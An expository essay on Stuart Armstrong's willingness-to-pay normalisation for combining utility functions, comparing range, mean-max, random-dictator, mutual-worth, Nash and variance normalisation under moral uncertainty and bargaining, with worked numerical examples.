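# Armstrong's willingness-to-pay normalisation for combining utility functions

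## Why utility functions need a common scale

A utility function represents someone's preferences by giving higher numbers to the options they prefer more. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers often want to merge several utility functions into one, either because several people share a decision or because one person is torn between moral theories or desires. The simplest way is to add them up, but each function first needs a unit, and the functions themselves don't determine what it should be. A rule for choosing the units is called a normalisation. In *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* (2019), Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, suggested that most such rules can be read as setting the unit by how much utility someone would give up to move from a worse outcome to a better one.

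### Arbitrary units

The usual construction of a utility function, which goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, starts from how a person ranks lotteries, meaning gambles that yield various outcomes with stated probabilities. If the ranking obeys a short list of consistency axioms, there is a function u on outcomes such that the person ranks lotteries by their expected u. This function carries more information than a ranking of outcomes. If someone is indifferent between getting B for certain and a coin toss between A and C, then u(B) lies exactly halfway between u(A) and u(C). The person's preferences therefore determine the ratios of differences in u, but not its zero point or unit. If u represents them, so does au + b for any positive a and any b, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures.

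Changing b doesn't affect how the sum ranks the options, since it adds the same amount to each, but changing a can. Suppose u gives 1 to option A and 0 to option B, while v gives 0 to A and 2 to B. B then has the higher sum, 2 to 1. Multiplying u by 3 doesn't change the preferences it represents, but it gives A the higher sum, 3 to 2.

The best-known argument for adding utilities anyway is a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi from 1955. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states it for a fixed population and a finite set of outcomes. It needs three conditions:

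- The ranking of lotteries by how good they are for each individual obeys the axioms of expected utility.
- The ranking of lotteries by how good they are overall obeys them too.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

The overall ranking therefore orders options by the expected sum of individual utilities, provided that we pick the right utility function for each individual from the many that represent the same preferences. Harsanyi's theorem guarantees that suitable units exist but gives no way to find them. As Greaves points out, the plain sum of separately constructed utilities is not even well defined, and Harsanyi established at most a weighted sum, a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + …, whose weights we choose by choosing a normalisation.

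### A theory held at one per cent

An example from Armstrong shows how much depends on the choice of scale. Average utilitarians think the best outcome is the one with the highest average well-being, while total utilitarians think it is the one with the highest total well-being. Someone thinks the average view has a 99% probability of being right and the total view has a 1% probability. In an otherwise empty universe, this person can create either one individual with utility 2 or a thousand individuals with utility 1 each.

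| Option | Average view | Total view | 0.99 × average + 0.01 × total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person with utility 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A thousand people with utility 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 10.99 |

The naive sum favours the thousand people, although the decision-maker is almost sure of a theory on which that is the worse choice. The gap between the options is 1 on the average view and 998 on the total view, so with these scores the sum favours the single person only if credence in the total view is below 1 in 999. Measuring the total view in units a thousand times as large also reverses the result, even though the credences and the total view's preferences stay the same. Its scores become 0.002 and 1, and the sums become about 1.98 for the single person and 1.00 for the thousand.

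Armstrong then adds a third option, ten thousand people with utility 0.000001 each, and a third theory, "exponential utilitarianism", which multiplies average utility by two to the power of the population. Even a credence of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ per cent in this theory is enough to make the third option win, although that option ranks last on both the average and the total view.

The same problem arises without empty universes. The philosopher Brian Hedden considered a policy that raises the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halves average happiness. If a unit of average well-being counts the same as a unit of total well-being, the policy scores higher than the status quo unless one is more than 99.9999999916% confident in the average view.

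The total and average views rank all outcomes with the same number of people identically, but this agreement doesn't fix a single exchange rate between them, because raising the average by one unit in a population of n raises the total by n. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) consider two extreme cases in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. If the theories are scaled to agree about the stakes in worlds containing one person, the total view settles nearly every real decision that affects population size, whatever the credences, while the average view settles them if the theories are scaled to agree about worlds containing 10¹⁰⁰ people.

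### Two tasks that need a scale

Armstrong's example is a case of moral uncertainty. For such cases, philosophers most often propose maximising expected choice-worthiness. An option's choice-worthiness is the strength of the reasons for it according to one moral theory. To find the expected value, one multiplies the option's choice-worthiness on each theory by one's credence in that theory and adds up the results. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, illustrates the rule with a lottery winner who has 40% credence in an impartial theory and 60% in a theory that gives special weight to family. Giving the money to the charity Malaria Consortium scores 1,000 on the impartial theory and 40 on the other. Giving it to relatives scores 10 and 60. The expected values are 424 and 40, so the charity gets the money even though the family-centred theory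 is more probable. People are attracted to the rule because it takes stakes into account, which explains why someone who thinks eating meat is probably fine might still avoid it in case it is gravely wrong. But the lottery winner's stakes, 990 on the impartial theory and 20 on the other, depend on the arbitrary units used to write down each theory's scores.

The other task comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. In June 2019 Armstrong published a research agenda for turning one person's preferences into a utility function that an AI could maximise. The agenda builds this function from partial preferences. A partial preference exists inside a person's mental model of some small part of the world and compares two situations that differ in one respect. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility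 function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he gives the example of someone going to a film who would like a friend to come along. The model contains the film, the person and the friend's presence or absence, and almost nothing else is relevant to it. Armstrong uses mental models because an earlier result he co-wrote shows that nobody can infer an agent's preferences from behaviour alone without assuming something about how rational the agent is.

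Section 2.3 of the agenda explains how to turn these partial preferences into full preferences that can be added. The AI groups similar partial preferences and extends each group into a full preference that compares all possible universes, though only on its own narrow criterion. For instance, a fear of mugging might become an aversion to pain, violence and theft everywhere. The full preferences will conflict, so Armstrong proposes weighting and adding them. He expects the sum to produce compromises because human preferences are rarely exact opposites.

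Utility functions must be normalised before they can be added. Armstrong's section briefly mentions two ways to do this. One is to fix a principled rule in advance, and the other is to use those of the person's own mental models that already contain trade-offs between the preferences in question. He adds that preferences about extreme situations, far from ordinary life, could get less weight, and he does not choose between the two approaches. The willingness-to-pay post, published a month later, proposes a rule of the first kind.

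Armstrong uses simple addition only as a default for preferences about the world. He told the Future of Life Institute that preferences about one's own identity tend to be more fragile, so he would combine those by a smoother process that keeps any of them from losing too much. He would let the person's preferences about their own preferences override either default. He wants the result to be a utility function mainly for stability, because an agent whose preferences do not fit one tends to lose value needlessly, which puts pressure on its preferences to drift.

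The second route has no obvious counterpart for rival moral theories. Someone who chooses between an evening with friends and an evening of work has compared the two, at least roughly, but Kantians and utilitarians have not agreed on how to trade their values against each other.

### Whether true comparisons exist

If there were facts about how the size of a difference in value on one theory compares with the size of a difference on another, the right normalisation would be the one that matched them. Philosophers disagree about whether there are such facts. James Hudson, Edward Gracely, and Johan Gustafsson with Olle Torpman have argued that these intertheoretic comparisons are never possible, and John Broome thinks they almost never are.

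The sceptics' most general argument is that if a moral theory is only a ranking of prospects, any unit represents it as well as any other, so no claim about relative size can be true. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, deny that a theory is only a ranking. Their example is Sophie, who used to value the welfare of friends and family above that of strangers and now values everyone's equally. She might have concluded either that personal relationships never added any value, or that she stands in a valuable relationship to all of humanity, so that strangers matter as much as her friends always did. The two views rank every option identically, yet it seems sensible to say that more is at stake on the second. If so, a theory includes its reasons as well as its ranking, and the reasons can help to fix the scale.

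Sceptics also point to swamping, the effect in Hedden's example. MacAskill and colleagues reply that nobody reasons this way about empirical questions. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the blast would ignite the atmosphere. Until someone had done the calculations, that possibility dominated any estimate of whether to go ahead, but this was no reason to think the end of the world would be less bad. The reply seems right that a lopsided result doesn't refute a comparison. But it doesn't help with average and total utilitarianism, where the difficulty is finding any exchange rate that is better justified than the others.

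People who reject comparisons between theories still have to act. Gustafsson and Torpman's advice was to follow whichever theory one finds most credible, which is called My Favourite Theory. Gustafsson abandons this approach in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022). Suppose someone is split evenly between two theories and expects news that will raise their credence in one of them to ½ + ε, with ε below ¼. They will then choose between a gamble worth 5 on the newly favoured theory and 1 on the other, and a safe option worth 4 on both. My Favourite Theory always recommends the gamble. But whichever theory is true, the news will favour it with probability ½ + ε, so the expected value of always gambling on that theory's scale is 5(½ + ε) + 1(½ − ε) = 3 + 4ε, which is less than 4. Always choosing the safe option is therefore better according to both theories, and the calculation never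 compares their units. Gustafsson extends the objection to other methods that try to avoid comparisons, including variance normalisation, which gives every theory the same variance across options. He still finds exchange rates between theories arbitrary, so it is hard for a sceptic about comparisons to say how to act.

More hopeful philosophers look for comparisons in what theories share. Jacob Ross and Andrew Sepielli suggested finding options whose value differences have the same ratios under both theories, and treating those differences as equal. This fails when different sets of options give different exchange rates between the theories. For example, utilitarians might count years of life directly, while prioritarians count the square root of a person's lifetime total. Extending a life from 16 years to 25 is then worth 9 to the utilitarian and 1 to the prioritarian. Extending one from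 64 to 73 is still worth 9 to the utilitarian but only about 0.54 to the prioritarian, so the exchange rate nearly doubles.

In *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, Tarsney instead bases the comparison on content the theories share. Clara is certain that pleasure has value but unsure whether beauty does. Her two theories give the same account of pleasure, so a unit of pleasure can serve as the common unit. If p is her credence that only pleasure matters, and one unit of beauty is worth one unit of pleasure on the theory that values both, then the expected value of an option is its pleasure plus (1 − p) times its beauty. Tarsney concedes that this works only within clusters of theories with enough in common, and that it can fail even there, for instance if Clara thinks value is objective on one theory and a human projection on the other.

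MacAskill and colleagues object that exchange rates can form an inconsistent loop. For example, one theory might value a unit of pleasure and a unit of knowledge equally, another might value knowledge and beauty equally, and a third might value a unit of beauty twice as much as a unit of pleasure. Someone can reasonably be unsure which theory is true, but pleasure, knowledge and beauty cannot all keep the same value across the theories that value them. Tarsney's account requires this person to have a further belief that explains the discrepancy. MacAskill and colleagues say this assumes the comparability he set out to establish. They favour a scale of choice-worthiness that exists independently of particular theories.

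Stefan Riedener's constructivism, from 2019, needs no such scale. Riedener holds that comparisons are the outcome of ideal deliberation, under certain epistemic norms, about what to do given one's moral uncertainty. They therefore depend on facts about morally uncertain agents. This view requires fewer metaphysical assumptions, but it makes the comparison depend on which norms govern the deliberation.

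Other proposals change the inputs. Jennifer Carr proposed in 2020 to spread credence over normative hypotheses that are not whole theories, so that there would be no theories to compare. Aboodi, in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons* (2022), replies that the problem of justifying value comparisons also arises for these hypotheses, though he thinks Carr's method can still be implemented. Makins separates two obstacles. "Choice-worthiness" may mean different things in different theories, and even where it means the same thing, the theories' scales are arbitrary. He proposes using how much the agent would desire an option supposing that a theory were true, instead of how much value the theory assigns to it. All the numbers then measure one person's desires, much as in Armstrong's second route. This helps only if people can compare the strength of a desire under different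 moral suppositions, which a sceptic may doubt.

### What a normalisation could be for

Someone can use a normalisation without having settled this dispute. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three aims, and the objections to each are different.

The most ambitious aim is to state how theories truly compare. A normalisation that uses only the pattern of a theory's numbers does badly at this. MacAskill and colleagues compare two forms of utilitarianism that value humans equally, one of which also counts animals. On the natural scale, a world with 100 humans scores 100 on both theories, and adding 800 animals raises the score to 500 on the theory that counts them. A normalisation that sets the gap between the best and worst options to 100 on each theory reduces the value of the 100 humans to 20 on the animal-inclusive theory. Someone who came to value animals would not accept that humans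 were therefore worth a fifth as much as before.

A normalisation can also limit the influence of high-stakes theories, even if their stakes really are high. Similarly, when combining people's preferences, one might scale down a "utility monster", whose preferences are so intense that they would determine every collective choice, out of fairness. But one can hardly be unfair to a theory, so scaling theories down needs a different justification, such as the thought that a theory with a very low credence should not determine how someone lives.

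The most modest aim is to set a workable scale where no true comparison exists. Range voting does this by giving every voter the same span of points, without implying that they all care equally. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do not choose between the aims, but Armstrong's agenda fits this last one best. He described his project as constructing a utility function rather than discovering an existing one, and he wanted the result to be adequate more than elegant. A scale for that purpose can be partly a matter of convention, so long as all the preferences it combines remain recognisable.

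## How to normalise by willingness to pay

In *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*, Armstrong imagines a game with two outcomes. The worse one will happen unless the player pays to switch to the better one, and the player pays in their own utility. The most that each player would pay becomes the common measuring stick. Call the worse outcome the baseline and the better one the target. The procedure is then:

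1. Choose a baseline and a target, described so that they apply to every utility function, such as "the worst available option" and "the best available option".
2. For each function u, compute N = u(target) − u(baseline).
3. Divide u by its N.
4. Multiply each result by the credence in that function, and add.
5. Pick the option with the highest total.

Suppose someone has to choose between four options and is torn between two utility functions.

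| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ (credence 0.4) | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| u₂ (credence 0.6) | 0 | 5 | 10 | 9 |

If the baseline is the worst option and the target is the best, N is 10 for both functions. B then scores 0.4 × 9/10 + 0.6 × 5/10 = 0.66, and C scores 0.6 × 10/10 = 0.60. A and D do worse, so the person should choose B.

The original units no longer matter. Tripling every number in u₁ would also triple N₁, and the division would cancel the change.

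In the 2018 post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong takes the options to be policies, meaning complete plans for what to do in each situation, and scores each policy by its expected utility. The "best option" is therefore the best the agent can expect to achieve, which may be far worse than the best outcome it can imagine.

### What it means to pay utility

A reader of the 2019 post explained that paying utility means doing something unpleasant outside the game to get a better outcome inside it. If the target is worth 10 more than the baseline, an agent will accept any outside loss below 10, so it never accepts a deal that lowers its overall utility. Nobody receives the payment. The largest loss the agent will accept measures how much the game matters to it compared with everything else it cares about.

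A utility function with a lot at stake has a high price N. Normalising divides the function by N, so it gets less weight than the function of an agent that would pay very little to reach the target.

A commenter on the 2018 post made this mistake, and admitted it, when proposing to scale all theories so that one actual dollar has the same value on each. This would stop remote possibilities, such as the worst thing an agent could do, from determining its behaviour. Dollars have little value on some theories, so the commenter suggested using a small slice of everything one owns instead. Someone objected in a reply that the value of one more dollar is a local property, so two very similar theories could get very different weights.

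The commenter withdrew the proposal for moral uncertainty because of a feedback loop. Suppose each of two theories values spending x dollars on its cause at log x. An extra dollar is then worth 1/x, so to give the extra dollar equal value under both theories, we multiply each theory's values by its x. Someone with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 starts by splitting $100 equally. Maximising the credence-weighted sum changes the split to $60 and $40. Recomputing the scale at the new budgets and maximising again gives about $69 and $31, then $77 and $23, and the less probable theory's share shrinks towards zero. Armstrong's procedure avoids this loop as long as its baseline and target don't depend on the agent's current choice. The commenter still thought the dollar was a sane scale for value learning, where an AI tries to work out what people want.

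### Choosing the baseline

Most familiar normalisations correspond to a particular game. For range normalisation, the agent starts under the control of its nemesis, who maximises −u, and pays to make the decisions itself. The nemesis would choose the worst option and the agent would choose the best, so N is the difference in utility between the two. In 2018, Armstrong was uneasy about this baseline because he could not see why the worst case should matter and suspected that it made extortion possible.

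Mean-max normalisation replaces the nemesis with a random process. The agent pays to choose in place of the process, so N is the best option's utility minus the average. Armstrong had long liked this normalisation because moving the world from a random outcome to the best one is, in a sense, an agent's whole job. His earlier post, *intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, came close to the willingness-to-pay idea. It described the same quantity as what an agent that didn't know its own utility function, and so could only act at random, would pay to discover it.

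In min-mean normalisation, the agent pays to replace its nemesis with the random process, so N is the average utility minus the worst. Armstrong saw no real meaning in it. Mean difference normalisation uses pairs of options drawn at random, so it has no single baseline. N is the average price the agent would pay to move from the worse option in a pair to the better one.

The baseline can also be a default, meaning whatever happens if nobody makes a deal. Armstrong's 2013 mutual worth solution uses the amount an agent would pay to move from the default to controlling all the decisions.

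### The random dictator

Armstrong gave up the random policy as his preferred baseline in *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, about six weeks after the willingness-to-pay post. One problem was that nobody had defined "random". Suppose an AI chooses A by printing one string and B by printing a longer one. Random typing will produce A more often, which seems a poor reason to count A as more likely. Duplicating an option also changes the average. If A leads to twenty further choices and B to none, it is unclear whether A counts once or twenty times.

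He thought a more serious problem was that a random policy includes options that no one would consider. In the four-option example, mean-max normalisation gives N₁ = 5.25 and N₂ = 4, and C beats B by 1.50 to 1.44. Suppose we add an option E that scores 0 on u₁ and −100 on u₂. E is not the best option under either function, but it lowers u₂'s average enough to raise N₂ to 25.2, and B then beats C by about 0.70 to 0.24.

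Armstrong's replacement was a random dictator, which picks one of the utility functions with probability equal to its credence and then does whatever that function ranks highest. A commenter on the 2018 post had suggested something similar. N is now a function's utility for its best option minus its expected utility under the random dictator. Duplicates don't affect this baseline, and neither does E, since no function ranks it highest. But each N depends on the other functions and on the credences, so changing any credence means recomputing every N.

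If the random dictator is already optimal for some utility function, N is zero and the division fails. This happens only when every function's favourite is also one of that function's best options. Armstrong's solution is to consider only that function's best options and use the other functions to choose between them.

The normalised sum can choose an option that everyone ranks second, which the random dictator would never do. Suppose n utility functions with equal credence each give 1 to a different favourite, ½ to a shared second choice and 0 to everything else. They all have the same N, so normalisation scales them equally. Before scaling, the shared option totals n/2 and each favourite totals 1, so the sum favours the shared option when there are three or more functions.

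This baseline counts popular views twice, a flaw Armstrong himself pointed out. Suppose two functions each give 1 to their own favourite and 0 to the other's, and have credences of 0.9 and 0.1. The random dictator gives the first an expected 0.9, so its N is only 0.1, while the second has an N of 0.9. Dividing each credence by its N gives weights of 9 and 0.11, so odds of 9 to 1 become an influence ratio of 81 to 1. Something similar happens when nine out of ten equally credible functions roughly agree. Armstrong considered using the square root of the credence, but he found that the obvious fixes made the result jump in some limiting cases, and he wasn't sure how much the problem mattered. It looks serious for moral uncertainty, because a theory that someone is 90% sure of would count as if they were almost 99% sure.

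### One choice under six rules

Each rule gives the following scores in the original four-option example. For mutual worth, D is the default.

| Rule | Baseline → target | N₁ | N₂ | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | nemesis → own control | 10 | 10 | **0.66** | 0.60 |
| Min-mean | nemesis → random option | 4.75 | 6 | **1.26** | 1.00 |
| Mean difference | worse → better of two random options | 4.88 | 4.25 | **1.44** | 1.41 |
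| Mean-max | random option → own control | 5.25 | 4 | 1.44 | **1.50** |
| Random dictator | random dictator → own control | 6 | 4 | 1.35 | **1.50** |
| Mutual worth | D → own control | 10 | 1 | 3.36 | **6.00** |

Only comparisons within a row are meaningful. A and D never win, so the baseline only affects the choice between B and C. B is 9 better on u₁, which adds 0.4 × 9/N₁ to its total, and C is 5 better on u₂, which adds 0.6 × 5/N₂. B therefore wins whenever N₁ is less than 1.2 times N₂. The ratio is 1.15 for mean difference, so B wins narrowly, and 1.31 for mean-max, so C wins narrowly. Calculating this threshold first quickly shows whether the choice of baseline matters in a given case.

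The rules disagree because control can raise u₂ by less when the baseline already scores well on it. Three of the four options score at least half marks on u₂, so a random choice averages 6 out of 10, while D scores 9. A higher baseline makes u₂'s N smaller and its weight larger.

### The slug and the galaxy

Armstrong designed mutual worth for bargains between agents with unequal power. His example in *Gains from trade* (2013) is a meeting between the New Republic, which rules a galaxy, and a slug that possibly owns one leaf. Under range normalisation, the slug's preferences count about as much as the Republic's, so the slug gets a sizeable fraction of the galaxy's output, which the Republic would never agree to.

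Armstrong starts from the idea that each side in a trade offers influence over its own decisions. He therefore scales each side's utility so that the default is 0 and full control of the other side's decisions is 1. The Republic could gain at most a leaf, while the slug could gain a galaxy, so the Republic has a tiny N and an enormous weight, and the slug has the reverse. The Republic's preferences then almost entirely determine which outcome maximises the sum.

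An agent can end up worse off than under the default. For example, mutual worth picks an outcome worth ½ to one agent and −¼ to the other if that outcome has the highest total. Armstrong accepted this because agents don't know whom they will meet. If they are equally likely to be on either side of such a deal, they gain more from the good deals than they lose from the bad ones. They also can't lose more, on their own scale, than they could have gained.

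Pivato had already proved a formal version of this argument for a very similar rule in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* (2007). It also scales each person's utility so that the status quo is 0 and dictatorship is 1, then maximises the sum, but it excludes outcomes that leave anyone worse off than the status quo. People who expect a long series of unknown bargains would choose this rule over every other rule that ignores the units of utility. The proof assumes that each person is equally likely to occupy each role, and that the size of the stakes is independent of the shape of the problem.

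One of Armstrong's commenters objected to this step in his argument. A powerful agent has little to gain from its partners, so it tends to win when its N is small and lose when its N is large. If it wins ½ a normalised unit when N is 1 and loses ¼ when N is 10, it gains half a unit of actual utility and loses two and a half. A net gain in normalised units may therefore be a net loss in the units the agent cares about.

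Wei Dai, another commenter, raised a simpler objection. Suppose Alice and Carol both value resources linearly, and Alice owns 1.01 units while Carol owns 1. Control over Carol's resources is worth 1 to Alice, and control over Alice's is worth 1.01 to Carol. After normalisation, each unit adds 1 to the sum if Alice has it and about 0.99 if Carol has it, so Alice gets everything. If Carol had owned slightly more than Alice, Carol would have got everything. Another reader noted that Alice should then refuse a gift that makes both of them richer if it leaves Carol richer than Alice.

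Armstrong agreed that his rule implied this. When utilities are linear in resources, the possible outcomes lie on a straight line, and maximising any weighted sum almost always picks one end. He saw no reason to prefer the middle, since a utility function already includes its owner's aversion to risk. He also expected diminishing returns to make such lines short in practice.

The first part of this reply is right about sums in general and applies to every rule in the table, but it doesn't explain why a 1% difference in wealth should decide who gets everything. Diminishing returns can also make matters worse, as another of Wei Dai's examples shows. Alice and Bob own one unit each. Beyond his first unit, Bob can gain only 0.1 more utility, spread over the next 0.9 units. Because he has so little to gain, the rule multiplies his utility by 10, and he ends up with 1.9 of the 2 units.

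Moral theories own nothing, so their default is harder to identify. The choice of default matters a great deal. In the four-option example, making B the default instead of D gives N₁ = 1 and N₂ = 5, and B beats C by 4.2 to 1.2.

### Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky

The best-known rule for bargaining from a default, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, doesn't fit Armstrong's framework. It multiplies the parties' gains over the default and picks the outcome with the largest product. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat moral theories as the parties and raise each gain to the power of the credence p in that theory:

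(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂

Here d₁ and d₂ are the utilities of the default. Tripling the units of u₁ multiplies every product by the same number, so the ranking of outcomes doesn't change. The rule doesn't need a common scale, so there is no N to choose. Armstrong said Nash's rule doesn't fit because it depends on the square of utility, and he left out variance normalisation for the same reason.

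A scale can be worked out after the product has been maximised. If lotteries between options are allowed, the outcome that maximises the product also maximises a credence-weighted sum in which each function's N is its gain from the default to that outcome. In the four-option example with D as the default, Nash's rule picks a lottery with an 8% chance of B and a 92% chance of C. The gains are 0.72 on u₁ and 0.60 on u₂, and with those as N₁ and N₂ the weighted sum ranks B and C exactly equal. These gains can't be used to find the lottery, because they are calculated from it.

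The economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a rule in 1975 that is closer to mutual worth. As Armstrong describes it, both rules set the default to 0 and full control to 1. Mutual worth maximises the sum of the two normalised gains, while Kalai–Smorodinsky makes them equal and as large as possible. In the example, ignoring credences, Kalai–Smorodinsky picks a lottery with about a 17% chance of B and an 83% chance of C, which takes each function about 15% of the way from D to its favourite. Armstrong objected that requiring equal gains usually lowers the total. Players can exploit this rule, Nash's and Armstrong's own by lying about their preferences, as he showed in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (2013).

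Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have the same difficulty choosing a default. They see no obvious fact about what would happen if moral theories failed to agree, so they suggest several candidates, including the worst result for each theory, a random dictator and doing nothing. These are much the same as the candidates for Armstrong's baseline.

In return, Nash's rule offers compromise. Suppose James is dividing a charity budget between poverty and animal welfare, and each of his two theories assigns value to its own cause in proportion to the money spent on it. Maximising any weighted sum of the two theories means giving everything to one cause, unless the two tie. If the default is the worst result for each theory, Nash's rule splits the budget in proportion to his credences, which is what many people in his position want to do. However, under this rule it is equally good to give the whole budget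 to one cause chosen by a suitably weighted coin. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like splitting would be just as happy with the coin.

What Nash's rule recommends also depends on how one divides up decisions. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to reducing extinction risk or to local homeless people. She is evenly split between a utilitarian theory, on which the donation matters most, and a common-sense theory, on which not killing matters most. If she treats these as two separate decisions, the rule recommends tossing a coin for each. If she treats them as one, it recommends letting the two die and funding extinction-risk reduction, which follows each theory on the choice it ranks as more important. In 2019 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was worse than at least one version of maximising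 expected choice-worthiness. In the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, they call it an open question whether bargaining or a sum of normalised theories is better.

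## Choosing between range, mean and variance

The six rules in the last table split evenly between B and C, so anyone who uses one of them needs a reason for preferring it. Ted Lockhart proposed range normalisation for moral theories in 2000, by analogy with giving every voter an equal vote. Andrew Sepielli replied that one could just as well equalise the gap between the best option and the average. Amartya Sen had made a similar point about people's utilities in 1970, suggesting a rule equivalent to min-mean. Sepielli and Sen both doubted there was a principled way to choose.

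Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord argue for variance normalisation in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. This method divides each utility function by its standard deviation, which sets its variance to 1. The variance is the average squared distance of the function's values from their mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance.

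### Equal say

One criterion for choosing a normalisation is the principle of equal say, which holds that theories with equal credence should have equal influence on decisions. It is meant to prevent swamping, in which a theory with very low credence determines nearly every decision because its stakes are so high.

The three authors disagree about whether the principle is relevant to how theories truly compare. MacAskill and colleagues use variance only for theories that cannot be compared, because there is no fact about which of those theories has higher stakes.

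Mean-max and min-mean normalisation both fail to give theories equal say. Suppose there are ten options, and a theory assigns 1 to nine of them and 0 to the other. Its mirror image assigns 0 to nine options and 1 to the other. Under mean-max normalisation, N is the maximum minus the mean, which is 0.1 for the original theory and 0.9 for the mirror image. Dividing by N therefore gives the original nine times the weight. Min-mean does the reverse. Willingness to pay explains the mean-max result, since a random choice already does well on the original theory, but it doesn't justify weighting the two theories differently.

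Range normalisation treats mirror images equally, but it ignores the values of options between the best and worst. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues illustrate this with Sophie, who has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism that bounds value between ten billion lives of agony and ten billion happy lives. Her other 1% is in an absolutist theory that divides options into permitted and forbidden. She can save her family from a murderer at the door by lying. If range normalisation covers all the options she might ever face, the lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as condemning ten billion people to agony is on the utilitarian one. She therefore shouldn't lie, even if her credence in absolutism were 0.000001%.

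Normalising by variance reduces the absolutist theory's weight, because that theory puts many options at its extremes while bounded utilitarianism puts very few there. But this doesn't guarantee that Sophie may lie. Suppose the lie would save four people and the absolutist theory forbids half of all options. Permitted and forbidden options are two standard deviations apart, the smallest gap such a theory can have. With a credence of 0.01 in the absolutist theory and 0.99 in utilitarianism, lying loses 0.01 × 2 and gains 0.99 × 4/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of utilitarian value, measured in lives. She may lie only if σ is below 198.

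Because variance squares distances, σ exceeds that limit if only about four options in 10¹⁶ have values of plus or minus ten billion lives. Mean difference normalisation doesn't square distances, so about one option in a hundred million would need such values. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues compare these rules with diagrams, and their intuitions don't distinguish variance from mean difference. Judging by these numbers, Sophie's case seems to count strongly against range, and mean difference seems to handle it better than variance.

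### Two ways to measure influence

The main argument for variance is formal. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues start from a theory that gives every option the same score and therefore never affects a decision. They treat a theory's scores for n options as the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. The indifferent theories form a line in that space, and a theory's influence is its distance from the nearest point on the line.

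The result depends on the measure of distance. For u₂ in the four-option example, which scores the options 0, 5, 10 and 9:

- With straight-line distance, the nearest indifferent theory gives every option the mean, 6. The distance is √(36 + 1 + 16 + 9) = 7.87, which is √n times the standard deviation of 3.94. Equalising this distance gives variance normalisation.
- If the gaps are simply added up, the nearest indifferent theory gives every option the median, which here can be any number from 5 to 9. The distance is 14, or 3.5 per option. Equalising it means normalising by the mean absolute deviation from the median.
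- If only the largest gap counts, the nearest indifferent theory gives every option 5. The distance is also 5, half the range, and equalising it gives range normalisation.

None of these leads to mean-max or min-mean. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer straight-line distance because it treats all directions in the space alike, though they admit that this choice isn't obviously correct.

It is hard to see why direction should matter morally. One theory might score four options 1, 1, −1 and −1, while another scores them x, −x, 0 and 0. To give the two theories equal influence, the gap between x and −x must be 2 if only the largest gap counts, 4 if gaps add up, and about 2.83 on the straight-line measure. Nothing in the idea of influence favours 2.83, so this argument rules out some normalisations but does not single one out.

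Their other argument is more persuasive because it measures influence on decisions directly. It uses the idea of voting power, the chance that one vote decides an election when every combination of other votes is equally likely. Suppose someone doesn't yet know how their credence will be divided between theories, and then shifts a tiny amount of it, p, to a theory on which option A is better than option B by g. The shift can change the choice from B to A only if B was ahead by less than about p × g. For a tiny p, the chance of this is proportional to g. A theory's overall chance of changing a decision is therefore proportional to the average gap between two options, and equalising that chance across theories gives mean difference normalisation.

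But some decisions matter more than others. A utilitarian cares much more about deciding correctly whether to let a million people die than whether to prick someone with a pin. If we multiply the chance of changing a decision by the value of changing it, each pair of options with utility gap g contributes g × g, and the average squared gap is proportional to the variance.

Measuring the value of a swing requires a unit, which the normalisation is supposed to provide. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore require the same scale to be used for measuring the value of a swing and for making the decision. They prove that variance normalisation is the only rule that equalises voting power under this condition.

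They find it more natural to count the value of a swing, which seems right for a decision-maker who cares about stakes. But the proof assumes that we start out ignorant, with every option equally likely to come out ahead. The normalisation equalises influence on average from that starting point, but one theory could still have more influence than another over someone's actual decisions.

### Variance as a price

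Armstrong left variance out of the framework in *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*, but the formulas allow a willingness-to-pay reading of it that he doesn't give. The variance of a utility function is half the average squared gap in utility between two options drawn at random. Variance normalisation therefore uses the same prices as mean difference, but squares them before averaging, then halves the average and takes the square root to get N.

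The gaps between u₂'s six pairs of options are 5, 10, 9, 5, 4 and 1, and their squares add up to 248. If we draw two options and allow repeats, there are 16 possible draws, and each pair accounts for two of them. The average squared gap is therefore 2 × 248/16 = 31. Half of that is 15.5, which is also the variance calculated from the mean.

This gives N₂ = √15.5 = 3.94. The variance of u₁ is 22.69, so N₁ = 4.76. B then scores 1.518 and C scores 1.524, so C narrowly wins under variance, whereas B narrowly won under mean difference. The results differ because squaring gives large gaps more weight, and four of u₁'s six gaps are 9 or 10. This raises the ratio of N₁ to N₂ from 1.15 to 1.21, just above the threshold of 1.2.

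The voting argument gives a reason to square the price, because a larger gap raises both the chance of a swing and its value. Otherwise, squaring looks odd if N is supposed to measure what an agent would pay.

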